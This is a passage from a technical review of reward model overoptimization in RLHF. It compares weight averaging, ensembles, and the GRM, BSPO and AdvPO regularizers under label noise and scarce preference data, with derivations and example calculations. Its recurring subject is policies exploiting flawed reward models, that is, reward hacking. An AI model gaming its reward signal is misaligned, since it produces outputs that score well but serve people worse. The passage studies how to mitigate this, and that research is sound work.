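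The judge, PaLM-L, also produced the training labels, so a reward model gets credit for learning any preference PaLM-L has for some kind of summary. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Ramé reports that the ordinary policy beat the starting policy 98.5% of the time and the WARM policy beat it 99.8% of the time. Win rates that close to 100% leave almost no room for a difference to show, so the direct comparison between the two policies is more informative.

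Ramé and colleagues don't report a matching win rate for policies trained with swapped labels, but they plot the control reward. The gains from weight averaging look at least as large with clean labels as with swapped ones. The best policies reached a control reward of about 11 in the clean runs and about 7 in the corrupted ones.

These runs are not directly comparable, because the KL penalty coefficient was 0.003 with clean labels and 0.01 with swapped ones. The lighter penalty lets a policy move further from its starting point, where differences between reward models matter more, so it could have enlarged the clean gains. An appendix includes a fairer comparison, clean runs with the coefficient at 0.01, where the best control reward was about 10. Most of the drop from 11 to 7 therefore seems to come from the swapped labels rather than the heavier penalty, although the appendix runs also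 continued for longer.

Overoptimization also occurred with clean labels. At a coefficient of 0.001, the worst control rewards in the clean-label runs fell below −7. Some of these runs passed a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, compared with the 8.4 that Coste and colleagues reached with best-of-n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines overoptimization under best-of-n sampling. It follows Coste and colleagues' setup with training sets of 10,000 to 80,000 examples, each with and without 25% label noise. Overoptimization sometimes appeared with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noise and with less data.

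Averaging more models also delayed the decline in the clean runs. The ten-model average declined later than the six-model one, but its peak was no higher. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the last four models were individually less accurate. They also found that the best penalty was lighter for WARM than for a single model, so a comparison at one fixed coefficient can favour either method.

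### Biases that every run learns

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove every bias in the preference data. They expect the averaged model to rely mainly on summary length if each reward model does. This follows from their formula, since a feature with p = 1 keeps its full weight. Its relative influence grows because the weights of rarer features shrink.

Experiments on a different task support this. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and planted artificial shortcuts in the training data, such as a special token that revealed the answer. When they averaged six models that had each learned a different shortcut, the averaged model lost almost all of the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models. When they averaged two models that shared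 one shortcut and each had one of their own, averaging largely erased the separate shortcuts but kept the shared one with only a small drop in accuracy.

Zaman and colleagues gave their models different training data, so the models' shortcuts could easily differ. The reward models in WARM all train on the same pairs, so every run is likely to learn any strong pattern in the labels. The later *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several components inside one reward model and has the same limitation. The paper says that merging may reduce variance when the components make sufficiently different errors, possibly at the cost of additional bias.

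Random flips may also cause some of this problem. *Aligning to Illusions* found that the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped. If every run relies more on length when the labels become less informative, the flips create an error that weight averaging preserves.

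## Do regularizers gain most when preference data are noisy or scarce?

GRM, a regularizer that Yang and colleagues developed, improves accuracy more when the reward model trains on 40,000 preference pairs than when it trains on 400,000, but several other regularizers in the same experiments gain more with the smaller dataset on some tests and less on others. The evidence on noise is thinner. GRM and a second method, BSPO, both keep their lead when some labels are wrong, but neither test gives a figure for how much the lead grows.

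### How GRM works

GRM stands for generalizable reward model. The score layer of an ordinary reward model starts with random values, and training it can distort the general-purpose features the network learned in pre-training. Yang and colleagues suspect that this distortion makes reward models worse at judging unfamiliar text.

GRM keeps the layer that predicts the next word (the text layer) alongside the score layer. Both work from the same hidden states, which are the network's internal features. Training minimizes

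(1 − α) L_reward + α L_text,

where L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and α is 0.01 by default. The text loss comes in three versions. The simplest, called SFT after supervised fine-tuning, is

L_SFT = −log σ(β log π(y_c|x)),

where π(y_c|x) is the probability that the text layer assigns to the chosen response, and β is a constant set to 0.1. This loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text.

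The second version borrows the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)]).

Here π_ref is the model before fine-tuning. This loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one. The third version leaves out π_ref to save memory.

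Yang and colleagues arrive at these terms by imagining a policy that tries to get the highest possible score, minus a KL penalty, while the reward model trains to keep that score low. The best such policy has a known formula,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and substituting it into the objective produces a DPO term and an SFT term. In the derivation, the reward model completely determines π*. In GRM, a separate text layer takes its place and only shares the hidden states. The derivation is therefore a reason to try the method, and doesn't prove that GRM resists overoptimization.

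The SFT and DPO versions should differ in how much they depend on correct labels. With the SFT loss, a flipped label trains the model to imitate the worse response, but that response is usually still fluent text, so the loss can still protect the hidden states. The DPO loss compares the two responses just as the reward loss does, so a flipped label reverses the comparison in both losses.

### Accuracy with 400,000 and 40,000 pairs

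Yang and colleagues trained reward models on two subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, without flipping any labels. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on three outside tests: HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench. The base models were Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

The table shows the ordinary reward model's accuracy in per cent and the gains, in percentage points, of GRM with the SFT loss and of a three-model ensemble with mean scoring.

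| Test and base model | Ordinary, 400,000 pairs | GRM gain | Ensemble gain | Ordinary, 40,000 pairs | GRM gain | Ensemble gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, Gemma | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 68.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| HHH-Alignment, Gemma | 73.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 70.3 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma | 71.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 69.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| RewardBench, Gemma | 68.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
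| RewardBench, Mistral | 76.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 68.2 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

GRM's gain is larger with the smaller dataset in every row, but the RewardBench rows use a variant with a simpler score layer. With the default layer, Gemma's gain on RewardBench is 2.6 points with 400,000 pairs and 2.3 with 40,000, so the pattern disappears. Yang and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

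The 10.1-point gain for Mistral is too large to dismiss in that way. About 6 points of it come from reasoning, one of RewardBench's four categories, where the ordinary model scored 57.9% and GRM 82.5%. An unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the low baseline, because an ensemble of three runs with different seeds still scored only 59.0%. The regularizer therefore seems to remove a weakness that most runs share and that averaging can't fix.

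With less data, the ensemble's own accuracy gains shrink in three rows and grow slightly in two, so they don't support a simple link between data scarcity and the benefit of averaging. But an ensemble may still help more under optimization, where the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates.

GRM's advantage also stops growing at some point as the dataset shrinks. With 8,000 pairs, the gain was 6.8 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.1 on MT-Bench, about the same as with 400,000. At 8,000 pairs, a reward model that kept its pre-trained network frozen and trained only the score layer reached 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 65.1%. The two were practically tied on MT-Bench. The HHH-Alignment result fits the idea that fine-tuning on few pairs distorts useful features, but by 40,000 pairs ordinary fine-tuning was ahead of the frozen network on both tests.

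### Other regularizers show no clear pattern

The DPO version of GRM gained 5.8 points on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs but only 1.3 with 40,000. The version without π_ref gained 6.3 points at both sizes. One possible explanation is that a regularizer computed from the same comparisons as the reward loss adds little when comparisons are scarce. The SFT loss uses the text of the responses, which contains far more information than one label per pair. But Mistral's RewardBench results don't fit this explanation. There, the version without π_ref gained 1.7 points with 400,000 pairs and 10.4 with 40,000, slightly more than the SFT version's 10.1.

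Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model directly for giving chosen responses high scores. With 400,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on both HHH-Alignment and RewardBench by 1.6 points. With 40,000, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.3 on RewardBench. A margin loss, which requires larger score differences between responses whose ratings are further apart, lowered Mistral's RewardBench accuracy by 1.8 points with the larger dataset and 5.4 with the smaller one. Label smoothing, which makes the model less confident in every label, didn't change Mistral's RewardBench accuracy with the larger dataset but raised it by 3.9 points with the smaller one. It raised Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 points with the larger dataset and lowered it by 3.4 with the smaller one.

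The SFT version's extra gain from scarce data is more consistent across tests. But Yang and colleagues made this version their default after seeing that it did best with Gemma and 40,000 pairs, which probably makes the small-data gain look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

Another experiment helps show where the SFT gain comes from. Yang and colleagues applied the text loss to ordinary pre-training text, such as web pages and books, instead of the chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs, the results were about as good as with the chosen responses. With 40,000, using the outside text produced half of the gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. A good part of GRM's benefit therefore doesn't depend on preference labels, and there is no obvious reason for that part to vanish when the labels are clean.

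The largest run supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues used GRM to fine-tune all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 700,000 pairs, and the result scored 87.0% on RewardBench. The baseline, an existing reward model that another group had trained from the same base model and data, scored 84.7%. Differences in training settings may explain some of the 2.3-point gap.

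### GRM under optimization

For the overoptimization tests, Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs that a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model had labelled. They ran best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

With clean labels, some of the baselines' gold scores levelled off or fell beyond a KL of 4 nats, or about 150 responses per prompt. Coste and colleagues, who used 46,000 pairs, had trouble observing overoptimization without flipped labels at up to 12,500 responses. The two groups used different models, so dataset size may not fully explain the difference, but the first result shows that overoptimization can occur without injected noise when the training set is small.

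The gain was still large. With Mistral proxies, GRM reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model, on a scale where unoptimized responses score 0. This 200% gain is well above the 75% that Coste and colleagues' ensembles achieved with a quarter of the labels flipped, though part of the difference must come from the ordinary model's low score.

Yang and colleagues then flipped 25% of the labels and repeated the tests with Gemma proxies. Most methods overoptimized more severely than before. GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. Its lead at the end of optimization therefore probably grew, but the paper shows the baselines' scores only as curves and doesn't calculate the gain with or without the added noise.

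The PPO tests put the baselines at a disadvantage because they use no KL penalty. Even with clean labels, the baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training, while GRM's kept rising. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare the final policies on 100 prompts. The GRM policy won 68% of comparisons and lost 27% with Gemma reward models, and won 73% and lost 21% with Mistral ones. Coste and colleagues found that a small KL penalty improved the final gold score for single reward models, so GRM's lead would probably be smaller with a tuned penalty.

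Accuracy was a poor guide to these results for at least one method. Label smoothing improved Mistral's RewardBench accuracy with 40,000 pairs. But when Yang and colleagues optimized against label-smoothed Mistral models trained on 20,000 pairs, the gold score fell rapidly and ended below the other baselines. So although GRM's accuracy gains at 400,000 pairs are encouraging, they don't show how much GRM would reduce overoptimization at that size.

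### Penalizing unfamiliar text

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* introduces behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), a way to keep the policy within the kind of text the reward model was trained on. BSPO changes how the policy learns from the reward model's scores but not the scores themselves.

The reward model again keeps its text layer, which learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the preference data. Let b(a|s) be the probability that this layer assigns to token a after the text s. BSPO treats a token as supported if b(a|s) is above a small threshold, 0.0001 in the main experiments. During reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow each token. BSPO updates it by

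Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] if the token is supported,

Q(s, a) ← Q_min otherwise,

where s′ is the text after adding the token, a′ is the next token, γ discounts later rewards, and Q_min is lower than any value the policy could otherwise get. The first line is the standard update. The second makes any unsupported token look like a terrible choice, so the policy learns to avoid it, whatever score the finished response would have received.

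BSPO's developers tested it on 30,000 preference pairs with clean labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, using proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO and most other baselines overoptimized, while BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest at every proxy size.

The experiment also showed why ordinary PPO failed. A proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the run, when responses contained only supported tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when they contained unsupported tokens. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common as PPO continued. Since no labels were wrong, these errors come from unfamiliar text, and a fix that avoids such text can help even without label noise.

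The same experiment is also an informal check on GRM, because all the methods, including ordinary PPO, used reward models with an added text loss much like GRM's SFT version and with the same weight of 0.01. PPO still overoptimized with clean labels. The BSPO paper also reports that the extra loss barely changed accuracy on held-out pairs, whereas GRM gained 2.7 points with a dataset of similar size. The models and data differ, but GRM's success in its own tests may not carry over to every setup.

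When 15% of the labels were flipped, every method reached a lower gold score than with clean labels, using proxy reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. BSPO still had the highest score and avoided overoptimization. The results appear only as training curves, without the numbers needed to tell whether its lead over PPO widened.

BSPO's gain may not depend heavily on label flips, because swapping two labels doesn't change the text of either response, so the set of supported tokens should stay nearly the same. Flips do make the reward model less accurate within that set, and BSPO doesn't correct this, which fits the drop in its own gold score.

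Scarcity differs from noise because fewer responses cover less text. In the smaller AlpacaFarm test, BSPO kept improving while PPO and worst-case scoring overoptimized early. That test also changed the prompts and the gold model, so it can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

The BSPO paper's human evaluation uses GPT-4o in place of people. The reward model was trained on a standard preference dataset with no injected label flips, and GPT-4o compared policies from steps 79 and 158 of training. The final BSPO policy beat the final PPO policy 63% of the time and the earlier, slightly better PPO policy 60% of the time, so stopping PPO earlier would have recovered little of the gain. PPO's own decline was small, with its win rate against the starting policy falling from 51% to 47%. The reported rates look like fractions of about 250 comparisons, which would give each a standard error of about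 3 points. PPO's decline could therefore be chance, but BSPO's lead is too large to explain that way.

A related penalty comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They estimate how uncertain a score is from the reward model's last-layer features e(x, y), using

U(x, y) = b √(e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)), with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

The sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. U is larger the less a response's features resemble those in the training data. Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the most pessimistic score layer that is plausible given this uncertainty. They prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately, as uncertainty-weighted ensembles do.

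In this formula, ten times as many similar responses make M about ten times larger, which divides U by about 3.2 if b stays the same, so the penalty shrinks as data accumulate. M doesn't include the labels, so flipping them can change the penalty only through b or the features. Ensemble disagreement, by contrast, rose sharply when Coste and colleagues flipped labels. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO did better than PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries.

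### Dataset size without a regularizer

More data reduces overoptimization by itself, leaving less for any fix to correct. Gao and colleagues found this reduction with clean labels, and the effect depended on reward model size. Above a threshold of roughly 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster as data increased, though they didn't reach the threshold noticeably earlier.

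Gao and colleagues also proposed, and found weak evidence, that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If they are right, an experimenter can create a baseline that is easy to overoptimize equally well with a small model or a small dataset, and perhaps with flipped labels, since random flips and scarcity both leave the model with less information. However, validation loss didn't predict which of Coste and colleagues' single models would overoptimize.

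Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data for 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, once with 25% of labels flipped and once with none. They conclude that ensembles add to the improvement from more data. They present the final gold scores as bar charts and don't calculate how the gain from ensembles changes with dataset size.

Their conclusion could hold even if the gain shrinks as the dataset grows. If an ensemble added 0.4 to the gold score with 10,000 pairs and 0.2 with 40,000, it would improve on the single model at both sizes, but the trend would suggest a much smaller benefit with 400,000. The largest dataset in the sweep had 46,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at that scale.

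### Repeated training passes

Coste and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data. The WARM reward models trained for 10,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or at least ten passes. With repeated passes, a model can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones.

A simple case shows why memorization affects wrong labels most. Suppose 25% of labels are flipped, and the model scores the truly better response Δ points higher in every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair pulls on Δ with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. That is 1 − σ(Δ) for a correct label and σ(Δ) for a flipped one, and the two pull in opposite directions. They balance when

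0.75 (1 − σ(Δ)) = 0.25 σ(Δ),

which gives σ(Δ) = 0.75 and Δ = log 3, or about 1.1. The average loss is then 0.56. A model that uses only features common to all the pairs can't do any better.

The reward model can still lower its training loss by learning details that identify particular pairs. At the point where the pulls from correct and flipped pairs balance, each flipped pair pulls three times as hard as each correct one, so memorizing the flipped pairs lowers the loss most. This helps only if the model sees the same pairs again, as it does when training runs for five or ten passes instead of one.

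The reward models in the WARM experiments agreed with nearly half of the swapped labels. If a model scored the pairs it hadn't memorized as accurately as new ones, it had memorized roughly three in ten of the swapped labels.

A baseline with that many memorized errors is easier to improve on. Different runs memorize partly different errors, so averaging across runs can weaken them, and a regularizer can make them harder to learn. A single model trained for one pass has fewer such errors to remove. The gains measured with flipped labels after five passes are therefore probably larger than they would be after one pass, even at the same flip rate. Coste and colleagues used five passes with both clean and flipped labels, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the flips from the effect of training on them repeatedly.

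A reward model also does some memorizing when the labels are clean, because it can always lower the loss by making its score differences larger. But what it memorizes from clean labels at least agrees with the gold ranking on the training pairs.

In Gao and colleagues' clean-label test, training for four passes made no difference to the gold score. But the reward models had only 2,000 comparisons to learn from and no wrong labels to memorize, and their validation loss was 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether extra passes harm a larger model trained on 46,000 pairs with a quarter of the labels flipped.

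Yang and colleagues found that validation loss levelled off during the second pass and didn't improve in a third. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network fixed, so their models had less capacity to memorize. When they trained all the parameters, they stopped after one pass because of the greater risk of overfitting.

At least one commercial developer has seen a much stronger effect, with reward model performance collapsing on a second pass over the same data. It now makes a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then trains on about 350,000 better ones. The second set alone is more than seven times the size of Coste and colleagues' dataset and 17 times the size of the one in GRM's overoptimization tests. An ensemble of reward models relabelled the first set, and the labels in the second come only partly from people.

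Some developers do have small datasets. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 human comparisons, and Dubois and colleagues trained on 10,000. For them, tests with 20,000 to 46,000 pairs are about the right size, and scarcity doesn't inflate the gains, though repeated passes over the data may. A developer with several hundred thousand pairs should expect a gain closer to GRM's 3 points on RewardBench with 400,000 pairs than to its 10 points with 40,000.

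## Why would random flips and scarce data favour averaging?

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors on which they differ but keeps the errors they share. Uniform random flips below 50% still leave the better response with most of the labels, so they don't push every model towards the same wrong ranking. They mainly make each model's scores more erratic, and averaging is good at reducing that kind of error. However, the members of an ensemble usually train on the same pairs with the same flipped labels, so they share many of the resulting errors.

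### Shared and specific error

Afrin and Shihab split each member's score into the true reward, an error c shared by all members, and an independent error u specific to that member. The mean of M members therefore has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/M, so averaging five members removes 80% of the variance of the specific error and none of the shared error. The review *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the same limit using the correlation ρ between members, which here is the shared fraction of a member's error variance. If ρ is 0.8, averaging can remove at most a fifth of the variance, however many members there are.

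This is why people who build ensembles try to make the members differ. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that a random forest adds randomness to its decision trees so that their errors are less correlated. The members of a reward model ensemble often differ only in their random seed.

### What a change of seed can remove

Let D be the training set, including any flipped labels, and S the seed. For a given response, the law of total variance splits the variance of a reward model's score into two terms:

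Var(R) = E_D[Var_S(R | D)] + Var_D(E_S[R | D]).

The first term is the variance between seeds when the training set is fixed, averaged over possible training sets. The second is the variance between training sets after averaging over all seeds. Averaging five members trained on the same training set with different seeds divides the first term by five and leaves the second unchanged. Flipped labels are part of the training set D, so their effect on the average model remains in the ensemble.

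*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much image classifiers varied between seeds and between training sets, by training 100 networks of each size, with ten seeds on each of ten training sets. As the networks became wider, the variance between seeds fell and the variance between training sets levelled off, until most of the total came from the training sets. If reward models behaved the same way, larger ones would gain less from averaging over seeds. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n win rates, which were highest for their largest proxies, suggest otherwise. But the classifiers were small networks trained from scratch, so they may be a poor guide to fine-tuned language models.

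Averaging members trained with different seeds can reduce some of the damage from flips, because the seed partly determines which wrong labels a model memorizes. Suppose that memorizing one flipped pair lowers the score of a good response by 1 point, and that each member memorizes the pair with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The expected squared error is 0.3 for a single member and 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7/5, or about 0.13, for the mean of five. If all the members memorize the same pairs, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

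Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance into parts due to the initial parameters, the training inputs, the label noise, and the interactions between them. Averaging over seeds reduces every part that involves the initial parameters, including their interaction with label noise. They warn that calling the first term of the total-variance formula "variance due to optimization" can be misleading, because that term includes these interactions.

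The parts of the variance can be calculated exactly for a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed. Label noise adds two parts. One comes from the noise and the inputs together, and averaging over seeds can't reduce it. The other also involves the initial parameters, so averaging M networks divides it by M. Both are proportional to the variance of the noise, so more noise increases both the error that an ensemble can remove and the error that it can't.

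In the gold reward model setup, clean labels contain no noise, so both parts would be zero, and flipping labels makes them positive. But the interaction between the initial parameters and the choice of inputs adds variance even when the labels are perfect, so ensembles can also help with clean labels, as they did in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, analysed ensembles of similar networks, all trained on one noisy dataset. Adding members reduced the variance due to label noise only down to a floor. They also found that averaging works best when each member has less regularization than would be ideal for a single model. This fits the suspicion that five passes over flipped labels make a baseline especially easy to improve on, and it suggests that regularizers and ensembles partly remove the same errors. Both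 analyses use squared error and random features instead of the Bradley-Terry loss and a fine-tuned language model, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for its size.

Giving each member its own data would also reduce the variance between training sets, but splitting 46,000 pairs among five members leaves each with only 9,200. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, those 9,200 are equivalent to at most 2,300 clean labels, as calculated below. Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which is barely below that figure.

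An experimenter could also give every member all the pairs but flip the labels separately for each member. This would exaggerate the ensemble's benefit, because the majority of five separately flipped labels is wrong only 10% of the time when the flip rate is 25%. Coste and colleagues' design avoids this because all the members train on the same corrupted copy.

### Flips as lost data

Suppose response A is preferred to response B with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in their true rewards. After random flips at rate ε, the label favours A with probability

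q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

which rearranges to

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies their bias towards the better response by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 25% halves it.

The loss of information is greater than that. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity, here Δ. It is p(1 − p) for a clean label and (1 − 2ε)² [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)] for one that may have been flipped. The fraction of information that survives is therefore

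(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

Since q is at least as close to 1/2 as p is, q(1 − q) is at least p(1 − p), so the surviving fraction is at most (1 − 2ε)².

At a flip rate of 25%, each label keeps at most a quarter of its information, so Coste and colleagues' 46,000 labels carry no more information than about 11,500 clean ones. The number of flipped labels is also about 11,500, but this is a coincidence. At their higher flip rate of 35%, the limit falls to about 4,100 clean labels.

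The bound is exact only for near-ties. If people prefer A 90% of the time, a label keeps 11% of its information at a flip rate of 25%. Gold labels without added noise are an extreme case, because the better response always wins and p is 0 or 1. Fisher information is not much use there, but we can measure information in bits instead. If the two responses seemed equally likely to win beforehand, a clean label carries 1 bit and a label with a 25% chance of being flipped carries 0.19 bits, which is also less than a quarter of the clean label's information.

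Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same factor from the other direction. They study a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, using the loss

[(1 − ε) L(label as recorded) − ε L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. For a policy with d parameters and n preference pairs, they prove that the estimation error is at most of order

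(1/(1 − 2ε)) √(d/n),

provided that the model is log-linear and the data cover its features well. Holding this bound constant as ε rises takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or four times as many at 25%. The information argument shows that at least this many extra labels are necessary, while the error bound shows that roughly this many are enough for the corrected method, up to constants.

Chowdhury and colleagues also applied the correction to a single reward model, trained on 10,000 pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. They then ran PPO to produce positive reviews. The average true reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. So methods other than ensembles can also recover from random flips, and one designed for this kind of noise can do very well on a test that injects it.

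The information bound implies that those 10,000 labels were equivalent to at most 400 clean ones, yet the result was close to the one obtained with clean labels. The task was easy, and the experimenters had removed pairs with similar true rewards. Losing labels matters much less when there are more than enough.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find this pattern in both theory and experiment. They prove that if the two classes of examples are far apart in the model's internal features, the error rate can stay near zero over a wide range of flip rates. When the classes overlap more, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also trained Llama models to recognize statements that express particular behaviours, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. Accuracy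 began to fall towards 50% at a higher flip rate for the better-separated behaviour than for the other. These experiments use DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model, but the same logic should apply to reward models.

A flip rate of 25% may therefore do little harm with 400,000 pairs but a lot with 20,000. To convert a loss of labels into a loss of gold score, we would need a formula for how overoptimization depends on dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied dataset size but did not fit an explicit law for it.

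Flips and scarcity also affect averaging differently. A smaller clean dataset has no wrong labels for different members to memorize, and every member lacks the same pairs. Scarcity can therefore raise the shared error more than the error specific to each member, which may be why Yang and colleagues' ensembles often gained less accuracy with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000.

### A best-of-n example

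A simple calculation shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose the true reward of a response is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance v. Let E_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.51 for n = 100. The response with the highest score has an expected score of E_n √(1 + v). As Gao and colleagues show, selection acts on the true reward and the error in proportion to their variances, so the true reward accounts for 1/(1 + v) of that score. The chosen response's expected true reward is then

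E_n / √(1 + v).

The percentage gain from an ensemble doesn't depend on n, because E_n cancels. These are the gains for the mean of five members over one member:

| Error variance of one member | Shared part | Error variance of the mean | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 4% |

If the error variance were inversely proportional to the information in the labels, and a flip rate of 25% left a quarter of that information, the flips would raise the variance from 0.25 to 1. Cutting a clean dataset to a quarter of its size would do the same. With independent errors, this increase in variance raises the gain from 9% to 29%. For n = 100, the absolute gain rises from 0.20 to 0.52, while the single model's true reward falls from 2.24 to 1.77. If 80% of the error is shared, the gain still more than doubles,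 but only from 2% to 4%.

Accuracy figures give some idea of which rows are realistic. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal assumptions to link a reward model's accuracy to overoptimization. Under these assumptions, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly is

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(1/√(1 + v)),

which is 75% for v = 1, a typical figure for the proxies in these experiments. If their errors were independent, averaging two such models would raise accuracy to 80% and averaging three would raise it to 83%.

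Measured improvements are much smaller. Averaging the scores of two reward models raised out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point in Ramé and colleagues' plots, both with clean labels and with a quarter of them swapped. Yang and colleagues' three-member ensembles gained between 0.3 and 3.4 points. Mistakes in the test labels hide some of the improvement, but would only halve it even if a quarter of those labels were wrong. The reward models in an ensemble therefore seem to share most of their error, at least on ordinary test pairs.

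That makes the best-of-n gains of about 30% and 75% in Coste and colleagues' experiment surprisingly large. If a gold score of 0 means an average response, as it does in the example, a 30% gain would require fully independent errors with a variance of about 1. A 75% gain would require independent errors with a variance of about 5, and members that rank only 63% of pairs correctly, so the example must be missing something important.

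### Errors that are larger on unfamiliar responses

In the example, the true reward of the chosen response rises with n regardless of the error variance, so the gold score cannot fall. One reason it falls in practice may be that reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar responses, and best-of-n becomes more likely to select one of these as n grows.

Suppose 1% of responses are unfamiliar, with an average true reward of −1 instead of 0. With clean labels, let the error variance be 0.0625 on ordinary responses and 2.25 on unfamiliar ones. With flips, let both be four times as large. A single reward model then produces roughly these true rewards:

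| n | Clean labels | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

With clean labels, the true reward levels off, and with flipped labels it collapses. The numbers are invented, but Coste and colleagues similarly reported that overoptimization was hard to observe without flips at the values of n they could run. The gain from averaging can also become very large. If the errors are independent, the mean of five members trained on flipped labels reaches about 3.3 at n = 10,000, because few unfamiliar responses get a high score from several members at once.

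Conservative scoring can do more than averaging here because it also uses the disagreement between members. With independent errors and flipped labels, the variance of the five members' scores averages 7.2 on unfamiliar responses and 0.2 on ordinary ones. Uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ = 0.5 therefore subtracts an average of 3.6 points from an unfamiliar response and 0.1 from an ordinary one, so unfamiliar responses almost never win. Coste and colleagues' results fit this account, since with flipped labels mean scoring overoptimized in best-of-n but the conservative rules did not.

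But neither rule would prevent the collapse if the ensemble's members shared 80% of their error on unfamiliar responses. The average penalty would shrink to about 0.7 points, while the highest-scoring unfamiliar response out of 10,000 would typically lead the best ordinary one by about 2 points. An ensemble's gain therefore depends heavily on whether its members disagree about unfamiliar responses, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs doesn't measure that disagreement.

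## Does human preference noise resemble random flips at a 25% rate?

A 25% flip rate is realistic for some crowdsourced data but too high for labels from annotators who agree more often. Uniform random flips match the rate of human error better than its pattern. People seem to make many of their errors on close pairs, some errors favor longer or more confident responses, and much disagreement involves no error. The pattern matters for ensembles because averaging can't remove an error that every member learns.

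### From agreement to a flip rate

Nobody knows the true label of a pair, so researchers usually measure the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators choose the same response. Suppose each annotator picks the wrong response with probability ε, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε),

and solving for the flip rate gives

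ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

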